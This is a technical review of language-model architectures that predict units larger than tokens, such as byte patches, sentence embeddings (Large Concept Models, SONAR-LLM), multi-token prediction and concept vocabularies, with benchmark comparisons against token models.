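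A model that sets its own boundaries can run more slowly than an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation. Existing software and chips suit texts that divide into a predictable number of units, and this kind of model produces a different number for each text. Hwang and colleagues estimate that H-Net takes up to twice as long to train as an ordinary model, and an unlucky batch of texts can exceed the available memory. Pagnoni and colleagues also warn that their model may be slower in practice than its count of operations suggests.

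Generating text also takes extra computation, because the large model runs only once per piece but the decoder still produces one byte at a time. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) modifies a similar model to predict several bytes at once, and proposes that the method would also work for H-Net and the Byte Latent Transformer.

Developers could save money by converting an existing model, but the conversion loses accuracy. When Pagnoni and colleagues built a patch model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its MMLU score fell from 66.3% to 63.7%, and its score on school science questions fell from 83.4% to 66.6%. Hwang and colleagues converted the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 into an H-Net, and its MMLU score fell from 56.1% to 51.9%.

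Part of the loss is unavoidable, because BPE splits depend on later letters. Llama 3's tokeniser splits "distill" into "dist" and "ill" but keeps "distinct" whole, so the prefix "disti" isn't enough to determine whether the "i" starts a new token.

The largest recent model that groups tokens into larger units doesn't learn where those units begin and end. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the model, which has 8.9 billion parameters, was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens and puts a fixed number of tokens in each group. It beat OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, by 2.45 points on average. Its larger size and a new training task contributed to this, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. Still, a model can apparently gain from larger units without learning their boundaries.

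At the byte level, Hwang and colleagues' version with fixed groups of six bytes predicted text worse than BPE. Fixed groups work better at the token level, possibly because tokens mostly begin where words do, so a group is less likely to cut a word in half.

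## Can a model predict whole sentences instead of tokens?

The chunks that models learn to form for themselves rarely match a whole clause. Researchers at Meta fixed a larger unit in advance instead. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) describe a model that reads a sequence of sentence embeddings and predicts the next one. They call each embedding a "concept", by which they mean a single abstract idea, and they assume that one sentence holds one concept. (*Dynamic Large Concept Models*, despite the name, is a separate project whose concepts are groups of a few tokens.)

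Barrault and colleagues compare writing to preparing a fifteen-minute talk. Speakers usually plan a series of ideas and choose the words as they go, so they could give the same talk again in other words or another language. Barrault and colleagues accept that token models may learn to plan like this without being designed to, but they expect a model with explicit levels of abstraction to write more coherent long texts.

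### From text to vectors and back

The Large Concept Model processes a text in four steps.

1. Splitting: a program divides the text into sentences and cuts any sentence longer than 200 characters at the next most likely boundary.
2. Encoding: SONAR, an existing Meta program, turns each segment into a sentence embedding of 1,024 numbers.
3. Prediction: the model reads the embeddings so far and predicts the next one. It repeats this until its prediction closely resembles the embedding of the sentence "End of text."
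4. Decoding: SONAR's decoder turns each predicted embedding into words, one token at a time.

Only the model in step 3 learns during training, and it doesn't operate on tokens. It would process the exchange about Jane as three positions instead of 28.

Barrault and colleagues chose the 200-character limit after encoding and decoding about 500,000 sentences and comparing the output with the originals. Without a limit, the splitting programs gave worse results, especially for sentences longer than 250 characters.

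Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built *SONAR* from a translation model. The decoder in such a model can normally look back at every token of the source sentence, but they removed this access so that the decoder had to work from a single embedding, the average of the encoder's final hidden states. They trained the system to translate between 200 languages, repair damaged sentences and give translations of the same sentence similar embeddings. Because each embedding has to serve many languages, it can't depend much on the wording of any one of them.

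### The averaging problem

A token model gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, so it can treat two different continuations as equally likely. Sentences have no such list. The simplest alternative is to have the model output one embedding and train it to reduce the squared error, which is the squared distance between that embedding and the real next one:

error = ‖predicted embedding − real embedding‖²

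Suppose the first speaker in the exchange is equally likely to answer "Can you pick her up?" with "Yes, I'll leave now" or "No, my car is at the garage". For simplicity, let each embedding be one number, +1 for the first reply and −1 for the second. If the model predicts +1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. If it predicts 0, its squared error is always 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0, which isn't the embedding of any reply.

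The same holds for any number of possible replies. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) contains a short proof for next-token embeddings, which works equally well for sentences. The average error is the sum of two parts:

average error = (distance from the prediction to the average of the possible embeddings)² + spread of the possible embeddings around that average

The model can't change the second part, so the best it can do is to predict the average.

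The average of two sentence embeddings can decode to a fluent sentence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the midpoint between "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" decodes to "I like to walk in the park". The same test averages a restaurant review that calls the food terrible and the service slow with one that calls the food excellent and the service prompt. The result calls the food excellent and the service slow. The test shows, as intended, that SONAR's embedding space is orderly, but a model that predicted this midpoint would write a review that neither customer gave.

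Barrault and colleagues found signs of averaging in their squared-error model. On short stories, its predicted embeddings were closer to the real next sentence than those of any other version, at a distance of 0.177 against 0.233 for the next best. When they decoded its predictions to text and encoded that text again, the distance rose to 0.237, slightly worse than that version's 0.231. The original predictions were close to the target but did not match any actual sentence. The decoded sentences also had little to do with the text before them. On a measure of how much the preceding ten sentences helped a small token model predict the new one, the squared-error model scored 0.062 and the best version scored 1.137. Barrault and colleagues suggest averaging as the probable reason but did not test it separately.

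### How diffusion chooses one sentence

The versions that worked best use diffusion, a method common in image generators. In training, a program mixes the real next embedding x with random noise ε:

noisy embedding = α · x + σ · ε, where α² + σ² = 1

The model receives the noisy embedding and the earlier sentences, and learns to recover x. It still minimises squared error, but the noisy embedding now contains some information about which sentence is correct.

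In the example with two replies, suppose signal and noise have equal weight (α² = σ² = ½) and the noisy value is 0.8. That value is almost ten times as likely to come from +1 as from −1, so the best guess is about +0.8. If the mixture were nearly all noise, the best guess would be close to 0 again. To write a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 40 steps. Its guess is close to the average early on and moves towards one reply as the noise falls. A different starting noise can lead to the other reply.

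Barrault and colleagues also tried to give the model a finite list of choices, as token models have. They approximated each embedding as a sum of 64 entries, each chosen from a list of 8,192. These sums rebuilt sentences only about 70% as well as the original embeddings did.

Barrault and colleagues compared the versions by training each, at about 1.6 billion parameters, on educational web text and then on writing stories from instructions. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama on the same data as a token-based comparison. The table gives ROUGE-L against the reference stories and a coherence score between 0 and 1 from a program trained to recognise texts with shuffled sentences.

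| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, squared error | 23.69 | 0.482 |
| Sentences, finite lists (better of two versions) | 30.87 | 0.847 |
| Sentences, diffusion in one network | 33.40 | 0.968 |
| Sentences, diffusion in two networks | 33.64 | 0.938 |
| Tokens, small Llama | 34.88 | 0.984 |

Diffusion removed most of the gap, but the token model still did better on both measures, with slightly fewer parameters. The models also differ in more than their units, because the sentence models depend on an encoder and decoder trained for translation. Still, this is a more direct test of sentence units than the comparisons with published models below. The larger units gave no advantage here, even on coherence, where Barrault and colleagues expected one.

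### Fragile embeddings

A predicted embedding is never exactly right, so small errors must not change the meaning of the decoded sentence. In SONAR's space they sometimes do, and Barrault and colleagues call such embeddings fragile. They measured fragility by adding noise to an embedding, decoding the result and comparing it with the original text:

noisy embedding = √(1 − a) · x + √a · ε

fragility = −(average similarity between the original text and the decoded text)

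Here x is the embedding after rescaling and a is the share of noise. The test covered 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Longer sentences were more fragile, severely so beyond 250 characters. Shorter segments were not always safer, because a cut in the wrong place can leave two fragile pieces.

The most fragile 5% were mainly web links, references, identification codes, numbers and text that switches between languages. Short technical phrases also tended to be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. Summaries of medical or financial reports depend heavily on numbers and technical phrases, and Barrault and colleagues warn that facts in such sentences may easily come out wrong.

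The weakness is partly in the decoder. Barrault and colleagues trained it further on English embeddings with added noise, and its BLEU score for rebuilding sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 75.9 to 87.6. Its output also changed more slowly as they added noise. Giving fragile sentences less weight when training the Large Concept Model improved its score on one measure of prediction and worsened it on another.

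### Summaries from the larger model

Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, divided into 142.4 billion segments of about 19 tokens each. They trained it further on instructions, then compared it with three published token models of similar size. The table shows results for CNN and Daily Mail articles (CNN/DM) and for the one-sentence summaries of XSum. "Fluency" and "main ideas" are scores between 0 and 1 from programs trained on human judgements.

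| Summaries by | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | CNN/DM fluency | CNN/DM main ideas | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum fluency | XSum main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.850 | 0.586 | – | 0.987 | 0.418 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.14 | 0.963 | 0.560 | 18.20 | 0.769 | 0.446 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.06 | 0.972 | 0.676 | 21.22 | 0.922 | 0.621 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.97 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 20.35 | 0.941 | 0.658 |
| Large Concept Model 7B | 36.47 | 0.767 | 0.459 | 23.71 | 0.683 | 0.284 |

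The Large Concept Model had the highest ROUGE-L of the four on both datasets, though T5, a smaller token model trained specifically on these summaries, scored higher on CNN/DM, at 37.56. The Large Concept Model also copied fewer three-word sequences from the articles than the other three. But its summaries were the least fluent and covered the main ideas worst, the opposite of what one would expect if sentences were the better unit for ideas.

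Barrault and colleagues suspect that the scoring programs favour text written by token models, because these models often scored higher than people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human XSum summaries had the highest fluency score of all, at 0.987, and the Large Concept Model scored below the human summaries on both measures in both datasets.

Long documents should suit a model that reads sentences, because the token sequences become very long. Barrault and colleagues tested this with 249 documents of about 5,000 words, asking for summaries of 5%, 10% and 20% of the original length. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

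| Length requested | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Large Concept Model 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.21 | 21.36 | 37.67 | 26.88 |
| 10% | 29.25 | 25.00 | 42.85 | 29.38 |
| 20% | 33.32 | 28.82 | 46.92 | 31.74 |

The Large Concept Model beat Mistral at every length and Gemma at two of the three, but it was 11 to 15 points behind Llama. The win over Mistral means little because Mistral ignored the length instructions and wrote summaries about half as long as the source. When asked for summaries 20% as long as the source, the Large Concept Model produced 14%. Its statements were better supported by the source than Llama's (0.61 to 0.63 against 0.49), but its coverage of the main ideas was lower (0.18 to 0.20 against 0.31 to 0.32). Barrault and colleagues point out that the model was trained on few long documents and that Llama's training data may have included the test documents.

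The model did worse at the reverse task, expanding a short summary into a full article. Its fluency score was 0.474 on CNN/DM, against 0.844 to 0.959 for the token models. Errors can build up more in a long text, but explicit planning should have improved this kind of writing.

### Languages the model never saw

The Large Concept Model trained only on English text, but SONAR can encode and decode 200 languages, so the model can summarise articles in any of them. Barrault and colleagues tested it in 42 languages on XLSum, a collection of news summaries. Its ROUGE-L was above 20 in Pashto, Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, and 30.4 in Vietnamese. Llama 3.1, which officially supports only eight languages, scored lower in many of the others.

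In the six test languages that both models officially support, the Large Concept Model averaged 20.2 and Llama averaged 19.7. The lead comes from English, where the Large Concept Model scored 23.5 and Llama scored 20.7. In the other five languages, both models averaged about 19.5.

These results show that a model can learn to summarise in one language and apply the skill in another when the units don't depend on the language. They don't show that the size of the unit made the difference, because SONAR learned the languages from large amounts of translated text, and the benefit for Pashto or Welsh could come entirely from that training. A shared embedding for every phrase, if someone could build one, might help in the same way.

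### Judging the embedding by its words

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, kept the design and changed how the model learns. Their model also predicts one embedding per sentence, but they don't compare it with the real embedding. They pass it to SONAR's fixed decoder and add up the decoder's prediction errors on the tokens of the real next sentence:

error = −Σ log P(token i | predicted embedding, earlier tokens of the sentence)

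Training then works backwards through the decoder to find how the embedding should change. An embedding halfway between the two replies about the car scores poorly if the decoder gives the words of both a low probability. The model also needs no diffusion steps, but it still has to choose a single embedding for each position, so both replies remain possible only if that embedding gives each a reasonable probability.

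Dragunov and colleagues first trained all the designs on short children's stories, with sizes based on token models of up to 900 million parameters. GPT-4o judged the models' continuations. For plot, the largest token model scored 7.0 out of 10, SONAR-LLM 5.2, the diffusion version 2.8 and the squared-error version 1.2. The order was the same for grammar and consistency.

They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on textbooks, Wikipedia and news, and tested them on summaries. On XSum, ROUGE-L was 18.5 for SONAR-LLM, 20.2 for the token model and 12.0 for the diffusion version. The token model's score varied by about a point between training runs, so its lead is modest. On CNN/DM it led by more, with 19.3 against 15.5 for SONAR-LLM and 10.1 for diffusion. Dragunov and colleagues attribute the wider gap to CNN/DM summaries reusing more of the article's wording. An embedding that keeps the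 meaning but changes the words is at a disadvantage there.

The diffusion model did much worse in these tests than in Barrault and colleagues' comparison, where it was only 1.2 points behind the small Llama. Dragunov and colleagues used Meta's own training code, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the reason. They trained on much less text, and diffusion may need more.

SONAR-LLM has trouble with exact details. In one test, a model has to find a number in a long text and repeat it. After training for this task, SONAR-LLM was right 21.6% of the time. When Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder too, accuracy rose to 41%. The same change made no clear difference to ROUGE scores for summaries, but a wrong figure barely affects those scores.

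Dragunov and colleagues also estimated the computation for models with 600 million parameters. Token models needed less for short texts, and SONAR-LLM needed less from about 4,096 tokens. The estimate assumes sentences of 60 tokens, three times the average in the 7-billion-parameter model's training text. With shorter sentences, SONAR-LLM would have to run more often, and texts would probably have to be longer before it needed less computation than token models. Barrault and colleagues estimated that diffusion models, counting all 40 steps, need more computation than token models only when sentences have fewer than about ten tokens. Both estimates are counts of operations, not measured running times.

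### Smaller pieces in one embedding

Two other projects combine several tokens into one list of numbers, but use pieces shorter than most sentences. *SentenceVAE* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a small encoder to the input and a small decoder to the output of existing token models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Its "sentences" end at commas as well as full stops, and average 11 tokens. This rule divides the exchange about Jane into five pieces, the same as its number of EDUs, but one piece is just "Anyhow,".

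An and colleagues report that their models ran 204% to 365% faster and used 86% to 91% less memory for a text of the same length. Perplexity, a measure of next-token error, fell to between 46% and 75% of its original value, but it doesn't measure whether the models summarise better. Barrault and colleagues point out that the model's output embeddings are of a different kind from its input, so it has to turn each predicted sentence into text and encode it again before it can continue.

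Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, group every four tokens regardless of sentence boundaries. They argue that a token carries only 15 to 18 bits of information and that larger vocabularies can't raise this by much. A vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows about a billion billion possible groups of four, too many to give each its own entry. A list of numbers can represent any of these groups without a separate entry.

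Shao and colleagues' first encoder was extremely fragile. Ten numbers were enough to recover four tokens with over 99.9% accuracy, but a tiny error in those numbers could produce completely unrelated words, and they found it practically impossible to train a language model on them. They solved this by using 128 numbers and adding noise during the encoder's training. Accuracy then stayed above 99.9% even with considerable noise. This suggests that some of SONAR's fragility comes from how it was trained, though four tokens are far easier to store than a sentence.

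To avoid averaging, Shao and colleagues train the model to produce random samples, and score them with a rule that rewards both accuracy and variety:

score = average distance between two samples − 2 · average distance between a sample and the real answer

In the example with replies at +1 and −1, a model that always predicts 0 or always predicts +1 scores −2. A model that picks each reply half the time scores −1, the best possible score. This kind of model produces a sample in one step, while diffusion needs many. Shao and colleagues report that their model matches strong token models with much less computation. The method improves speed, but a fixed group of four tokens corresponds to an idea only by accident.

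In 2026 several projects combined larger units with ordinary token output. The model in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* predicts a weighted mixture of entries from a finite list of concepts, and a decoder then uses that mixture to choose each token. Averaging should do less harm in this design, because the decoder also receives the earlier tokens and can settle on one continuation. The model in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* predicts larger units only during training and writes tokens as usual.

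### What a sentence loses

A single embedding has to keep both the meaning and the exact wording of a sentence, and these aims conflict. Duquenne and colleagues measured the conflict by training SONAR in several ways. In the table, the first score is BLEU for rebuilding the same sentence. The second is the error rate in finding a sentence's English translation when it is mixed with versions in which a name, number or cause has changed. Both are averages over 200 languages.

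| Training | Rebuilding the sentence (higher is better) | Errors in finding the translation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and exact copying | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Final SONAR | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| Final SONAR, decoder trained further | 41.7 | 15.2% |

Training the encoder to copy sentences made it excellent at preserving their words but poor at grouping them by meaning. Duquenne and colleagues chose the version that was better at meaning. Rebuilding sentences works much better in English than these averages suggest, with a BLEU score of almost 80 in Barrault and colleagues' tests.

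After encoding and decoding, one long English sentence about a diabetes researcher kept his name, job and university, but "chair" became "chairman", "cautioned" became "warned", and "early days" became "early stages". These changes would do little harm in a summary, but they would matter in a contract or a quotation.

Negation is a more serious risk because one small word reverses the meaning. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tests whether an embedding places a negated sentence further from the original than a garbled version. Some encoders did this, but FastText, an older method, placed the negated sentence closer. The test worked less well on longer sentences. An encoder like FastText would give "The roof is safe" and "The roof is not safe" similar embeddings, so a model that predicted one with a small error might write the other.

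SONAR's successor, *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), is better at such distinctions, reducing the error rate in finding translations among altered versions from 15.3% to 6.1% in 201 languages. Part of the improvement came from replacing the squared-error training loss with one that pulls the embeddings of translations together and pushes other sentences away, including near copies with small changes in meaning.

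They also showed that sentence embeddings can hold nearly all of a text's wording. They encoded 100 documents, averaging 6,725 characters, as sequences of sentence embeddings and trained a model to reproduce the documents from them. Its BLEU score was 99.71 out of 100, so information lost in the embedding is probably not the main obstacle for the latest encoders. In that test, though, the model had the true embeddings of the whole document. A Large Concept Model has to predict the embeddings, and the problems come from its prediction errors.

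Janeiro and colleagues' own language model, Spectrum, avoids this step. It reads a document as sentence embeddings and writes its answer in tokens. After training on English text alone, it correctly answered 61.9% of reading-comprehension questions about texts in 122 language varieties, compared with 53.0% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama it was built on and 63.1% for a Llama with 8 billion parameters. At choosing the right ending for a passage, it was somewhat worse than the smaller Llama in English but nearly ten points better in languages with little training data. As with the Large Concept Model, the clearest gain is in the range of languages the model can handle.

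### Whether a sentence is the size of an idea

Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts, and their limit is 200. Shorter sentences can hold several too. The sentence about the clinic closing in March has 99 characters and three EDUs, one of which begins with "because". A system that reads tokens has separate tokens for that word and for the two clauses it connects. The Large Concept Model puts all three clauses and the links between them into one embedding. It can't drop two of the clauses, so it has to predict a new embedding to write a summary that mentions only the closure.

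Other sentences are too short to have a meaning of their own. SONAR encodes each sentence separately, so "Yes" gets the same embedding whatever question it answers, and the embedding of "Can you pick her up?" doesn't include who "her" is. The main network has to work this out from earlier embeddings, much as a token model does from earlier tokens. This matters most in conversation. Barrault and colleagues tested stories and summaries, and Dragunov and colleagues tested those and added the number test, so neither project measured how well a sentence model follows a dialogue.

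Most sentences also occur only once in the training text, so a sentence model has to generalise from similar ones. Barrault and colleagues note that the next sentence is harder to predict than the next token, even with a long context, because so many sentences could follow. They suggest giving one sentence several embeddings, or splitting text into conceptual units that more documents share, but admit that such units would be difficult to build for every language.

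A plan for a paragraph may better match what people mean by an idea. In a first experiment, Barrault and colleagues had Llama 3.1 briefly describe the topic of each of 320 million paragraphs. They then trained a version of the Large Concept Model to predict an embedding of the next topic before writing the paragraph. Llama 3.1 rated the coherence of this model's stories at 2.82 out of 5, against 2.74 for the same model without plans. The difference was statistically significant but very small, and Llama 3.1 had also written the topic descriptions.

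Janeiro and colleagues extended their encoder to whole documents. They tested whether it could find the English translation of a talk among versions with a sentence removed, replaced or moved. The original encoder, trained on sentences, chose the wrong version 7.7% of the time, and a smaller one trained further on paragraphs did so 2.3% of the time. One embedding can therefore capture the order and completeness of a document, at least well enough for a search. To write from such an embedding, a model would also have to recover what each sentence said, which they did not test.

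## Can larger units be added to a model that still writes tokens?

A model that predicts whole sentences has to recover every word from one embedding, and it often gets names, numbers and wording wrong. A compromise is to keep ordinary tokens for reading and writing and add something larger, such as a training target several tokens long, a memory of earlier sentences or a forecast of the next stretch of text. These experiments can test whether a model gains from also learning about larger pieces, but they can't test whether tokens are the wrong size for input, because the tokeniser usually stays the same. Several projects call their pieces "concepts", though these range from one word to a whole sentence.

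### Predicting several tokens at once

Suppose a model has read the friend's answer as far as "because the meeting". Next-token prediction trains it to predict "fell". Multi-token prediction trains it to predict "fell", "through", the full stop and "Can" from the same hidden state. The training error for n tokens is

error = −Σₜ Σᵢ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

With n = 1, this is next-token prediction. For larger n, the model has n output parts, called heads, on top of one shared network. Each head predicts the token at one of the next n positions without using the other heads' predictions. After training, the model can write text with the first head alone.

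Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, compared such models with next-token models that had the same number of parameters. A four-token model has three extra heads of one layer each, so they removed three layers from its shared network. On a test of writing short programs, the largest models, with 13 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of the problems at the first attempt with four-token training and 26.0% without it. The smallest, with 300 million, solved 1.0% with it and 1.8% without it.

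For ordinary text, they trained models with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion or 500 billion tokens, then trained each model further on eight summarisation datasets. The table gives the ROUGE-L score of the next-token model and the change in score for models trained to predict two or four tokens.

| Dataset | Next token, 200 billion | Next token, 500 billion | Two tokens, 200 billion | Two tokens, 500 billion | Four tokens, 200 billion | Four tokens, 500 billion |
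|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 29.72 | 30.51 | +0.66 | +0.48 | +0.49 | +0.37 |
| Multi-News (several articles at once) | 23.82 | 24.22 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.26 |
| OrangeSum (French news) | 23.62 | 23.91 | +0.36 | +0.23 | +0.51 | +0.66 |
| pn-summary (Persian news) | 1.02 | 0.91 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 42.59 | 43.92 | +0.90 | −0.10 | +0.51 | +0.63 |
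| ThaiSum (Thai news) | 44.92 | 45.31 | +0.64 | +0.76 | +1.12 | +0.89 |
| WikiSummary (Persian Wikipedia) | 10.11 | 12.69 | +0.65 | −0.17 | −0.28 | −0.99 |
| XSum | 34.03 | 35.18 | +0.67 | +0.79 | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Average | 26.23 | 27.08 | +0.51 | +0.28 | +0.46 | +0.31 |

Multi-token training raised scores in 28 of the 32 comparisons, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small. Training the next-token model on 500 billion tokens instead of 200 billion added 0.85 points on average, more than either kind of multi-token training did. The benefit of multi-token training also shrank as the amount of training text grew. The Persian news scores, at about 1 out of 100, are too low to be informative and could be due to a fault in the scoring of non-Latin text.

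The detailed scores suggest that part of the gain comes from slightly longer summaries. For the four-token models trained on 500 billion tokens, recall (the share of the human summary they recovered) rose by 0.57 points, but precision (the share of their own words that matched it) fell by 0.09. Longer summaries would produce this pattern.

SAMSum is the only dialogue test in the set, and three of its four changes are positive. The scores measure overlap with a human summary of a chat, so they don't measure whether the model got better at tracking who promised what.

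In the same models, two-token training matched next-token training on multiple-choice questions, and four-token training was slightly worse. On school maths problems, two-token training did better than next-token training after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra targets help a model acquire a skill from limited text, but hinder it once it has the skill.

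"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" speculates that the gains come from giving more weight to words that decide what follows. After "the meeting", a speaker could say "fell through" or "ran late", so "fell" is hard to predict, but "through" is then easy. Next-token training counts the hard choice once. In two-token training, the choice affects three predictions, which are "fell" from "the", "fell" from "meeting", and "through" from "meeting". A choice with no consequences, such as "anyhow" instead of "anyway", affects only two. With n-token training, a decisive word counts n(n + 1)/2 times and an inconsequential one n times, so four-token training gives decisive words 2.5 times the relative weight.

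The largest gain came from a model that read and wrote single bytes. It solved 19.3% of the programming problems when trained to predict only the next byte, and 32.3% when trained to predict the next eight. On this test, the best window was eight bytes for the byte model and four tokens for token models. These cover roughly similar amounts of code, since a token in the training text averaged about 2.7 bytes. Predicting only the next unit seems to do most harm when the unit is very small, as the mismatch claim would suggest, but predicting more than a few tokens ahead gave no further gain.

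That range is shorter than most clauses. It also has no boundaries, because a new four-token window starts at every token. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, a 2026 ICLR paper, likewise criticises the method for capturing mostly short-range dependencies. Its alternative is to train an extra head to predict a compact summary of the text much further ahead. One version of this summary is a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order.

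### Multi-token prediction in released models

The main practical benefit of the extra heads is speed. They guess the next few tokens, and the model checks all the guesses in one run and keeps those that match what it would have written. Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote ordinary text 2.7 times as fast this way and code 3 times as fast. Training the four-token version took about 7% longer, which they attribute to their software.

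DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a lighter form. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* explains that the main network still learns to predict the next token, while one added layer learns to predict the token after that, so the extra target reaches two tokens ahead rather than four. In the report's own version, the added layer's error counts 0.3 times as much as the main network's.

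*Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a method by Gerontopoulos and colleagues that adds learned "register tokens" to an existing model without changing its original parameters. In *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues train an existing model to produce several tokens at a time without a second model to check them. Their aim is faster writing, so this work provides little evidence about whether larger units improve understanding.

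When Gloeckle and colleagues tried to add four-token prediction to Llama 2 by further training, they found no significant improvement.

### Groups of four tokens as "concepts"

Multi-token prediction still scores single tokens. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) introduce ConceptLM, which adds a target that covers four tokens together.

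1. One or more ordinary layers turn the tokens into hidden states, and the model averages these states over each group of four.
2. It cuts each average into segments and matches every segment to the nearest of 64 learned entries. Training moves the entries closer to the averages they match. These entries form the "concept vocabulary".
3. Two further layers read the sequence of averages and predict the next one. For each segment they give a weight to every entry, and the prediction is the weighted mixture of the entries.
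4. The model adds the predicted mixture to the hidden states from which it will predict the next four tokens. The remaining layers then choose those tokens one at a time.

The model learns from three errors at once: the usual next-token error, the squared distance between the predicted and the real average, and the distance between the averages and their nearest entries.

The 28 tokens of the exchange about Jane would make seven groups:

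I think Jane's / train is late. / Anyhow, she's / taking her time, / because the meeting fell / through. Can you / pick her up?

Two or three of these look like units of meaning. But the cut after "fell" splits the expression "fell through", and the next group, "through. Can you", joins the end of one sentence to the start of a request. After "because the meeting fell", the model has to predict the concept for that whole group before it has written "through". The cuts depend only on counting, so one extra word at the start would move all of them.

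The vocabulary isn't a list of ideas either. In a model with 12 segments, the entries allow 64¹² combinations, about 4.7 billion trillion, which is several hundred times the number of possible four-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000. Training doesn't require "taking her time" and "in no hurry" to share an entry, though they may if their hidden states are similar.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model designs, and averaged their scores over nine tasks. They included ContextLM, an earlier system that also processes tokens in groups but has no concept vocabulary.

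| Model | GPT-2 design, 1.5 billion parameters | Pythia design, 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token model | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| Token model with two extra layers | 43.5 | – |
| ContextLM | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| ConceptLM | 45.1 | 48.3 |

Grouping added about a point, and the explicit vocabulary added 0.1. In a test with a smaller model, Liu and colleagues trained the same network with parts of the training target removed. The model scored 40.3% with the full target, 39.6% with the next-token target alone, and 39.5% when they added concept prediction without training the vocabulary. Learning to predict concepts therefore helps a little, but much of the gain comes from extra layers that work on a shorter sequence.

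The largest GPT-2 version's score rose from 39.3% to 42.9% on LAMBADA, which requires the context of a whole story. On the RACE reading-comprehension exams, its score rose only from 30.4% to 30.6%, and the larger Pythia version's score fell from 30.7% to 30.2%. Liu and colleagues did not test summarisation or dialogue.

They also added concept layers to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it on 9.6 billion more tokens. It averaged 47.6 on four tests, compared with 47.5 for the original model after the same extra training and 47.2 for a version with two extra token layers. Their headline gain of 0.4 is over the weaker of these two baselines. The clearer benefit was training time, which was 71 hours for the concept version and 80 hours for the version with extra token layers.

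### Next concept prediction at 8.9 billion parameters

The model in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* applies the idea at a much larger scale and from the start of training. It has 16 token layers, then eight concept layers, then 16 more token layers. Each concept is again the average over four tokens. The concept vocabulary has 32 segments with 128 entries each. The concept layers run once per four tokens, so all eight take about as much computation as two ordinary layers.

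After 5.73 trillion tokens, the model had a lower next-token error than OLMo 3, whose design it extends. It reached OLMo 3's final error after 51.3% of the text. Most of its 2.45-point lead in average score came from school maths problems (45.3% against 39.3%), programming and common-sense questions. A second stage of training on 100 billion tokens of more specialised text cut the lead to 0.59 points, and the new model fell behind on programming (38.8% against 39.4%).

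The new model has an advantage in the comparison with OLMo 3 because it has more parameters and new connections that let each layer use the outputs of many earlier layers. The team ran two tests that separate these effects.

In the first test, they trained ordinary token models of different depths on the first 200 billion tokens. NCP-ArchPreview clearly beat one that used the same amount of computation. A 40-layer token model with as many parameters as NCP-ArchPreview had a slightly lower final error, while NCP-ArchPreview used 85% as much computation. The concept layers therefore add capacity with less computation than extra token layers would, but the test doesn't show that forecasting concepts makes a model better than a token model of the same size.

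In the second test, the team added the same new connections to smaller models, in the 3-billion-parameter class, and trained them on 150 billion tokens. They also tried the DeepSeek-style extra layer.

| Model | Average next-token error | Change in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Token model | 2.3805 | – |
| Token model with two-ahead prediction | 2.3739 | +15.6% |
| Concept model | 2.3707 | −0.6% |
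| Concept model with two-ahead prediction | 2.3664 | +15.0% |

Concepts lowered the error by more than two-ahead prediction did, without extra compute, and the two gains partly added up. Both gains were tiny. A fall of 0.0098 means the model gave the correct token a probability about 1% higher on average. In another test, on a concept model of about 1 billion parameters, the new connections alone lowered the error by 0.0323. The tests used different model sizes and averaging, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the connections may account for more of the improvement than the concepts do.

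Lower training error also didn't guarantee better answers. The team tried three mixtures of text for the second stage, and the one with the lowest final training error gave the worst results on most tasks.

The evaluation has no summarisation test. Its only conversational material is CoQA, the set of linked questions about a passage, scored by bits per byte on the correct answers. On CoQA, the concept model did slightly worse than OLMo 3 after the first stage (0.370 against 0.366) and clearly worse after the second (0.345 against 0.305). It was also worse on SQuAD, which asks single questions about a passage. The model reads at most 8,192 tokens, and the team has left training on longer documents for later, although a shorter sequence of concepts ought to help most with long reports.

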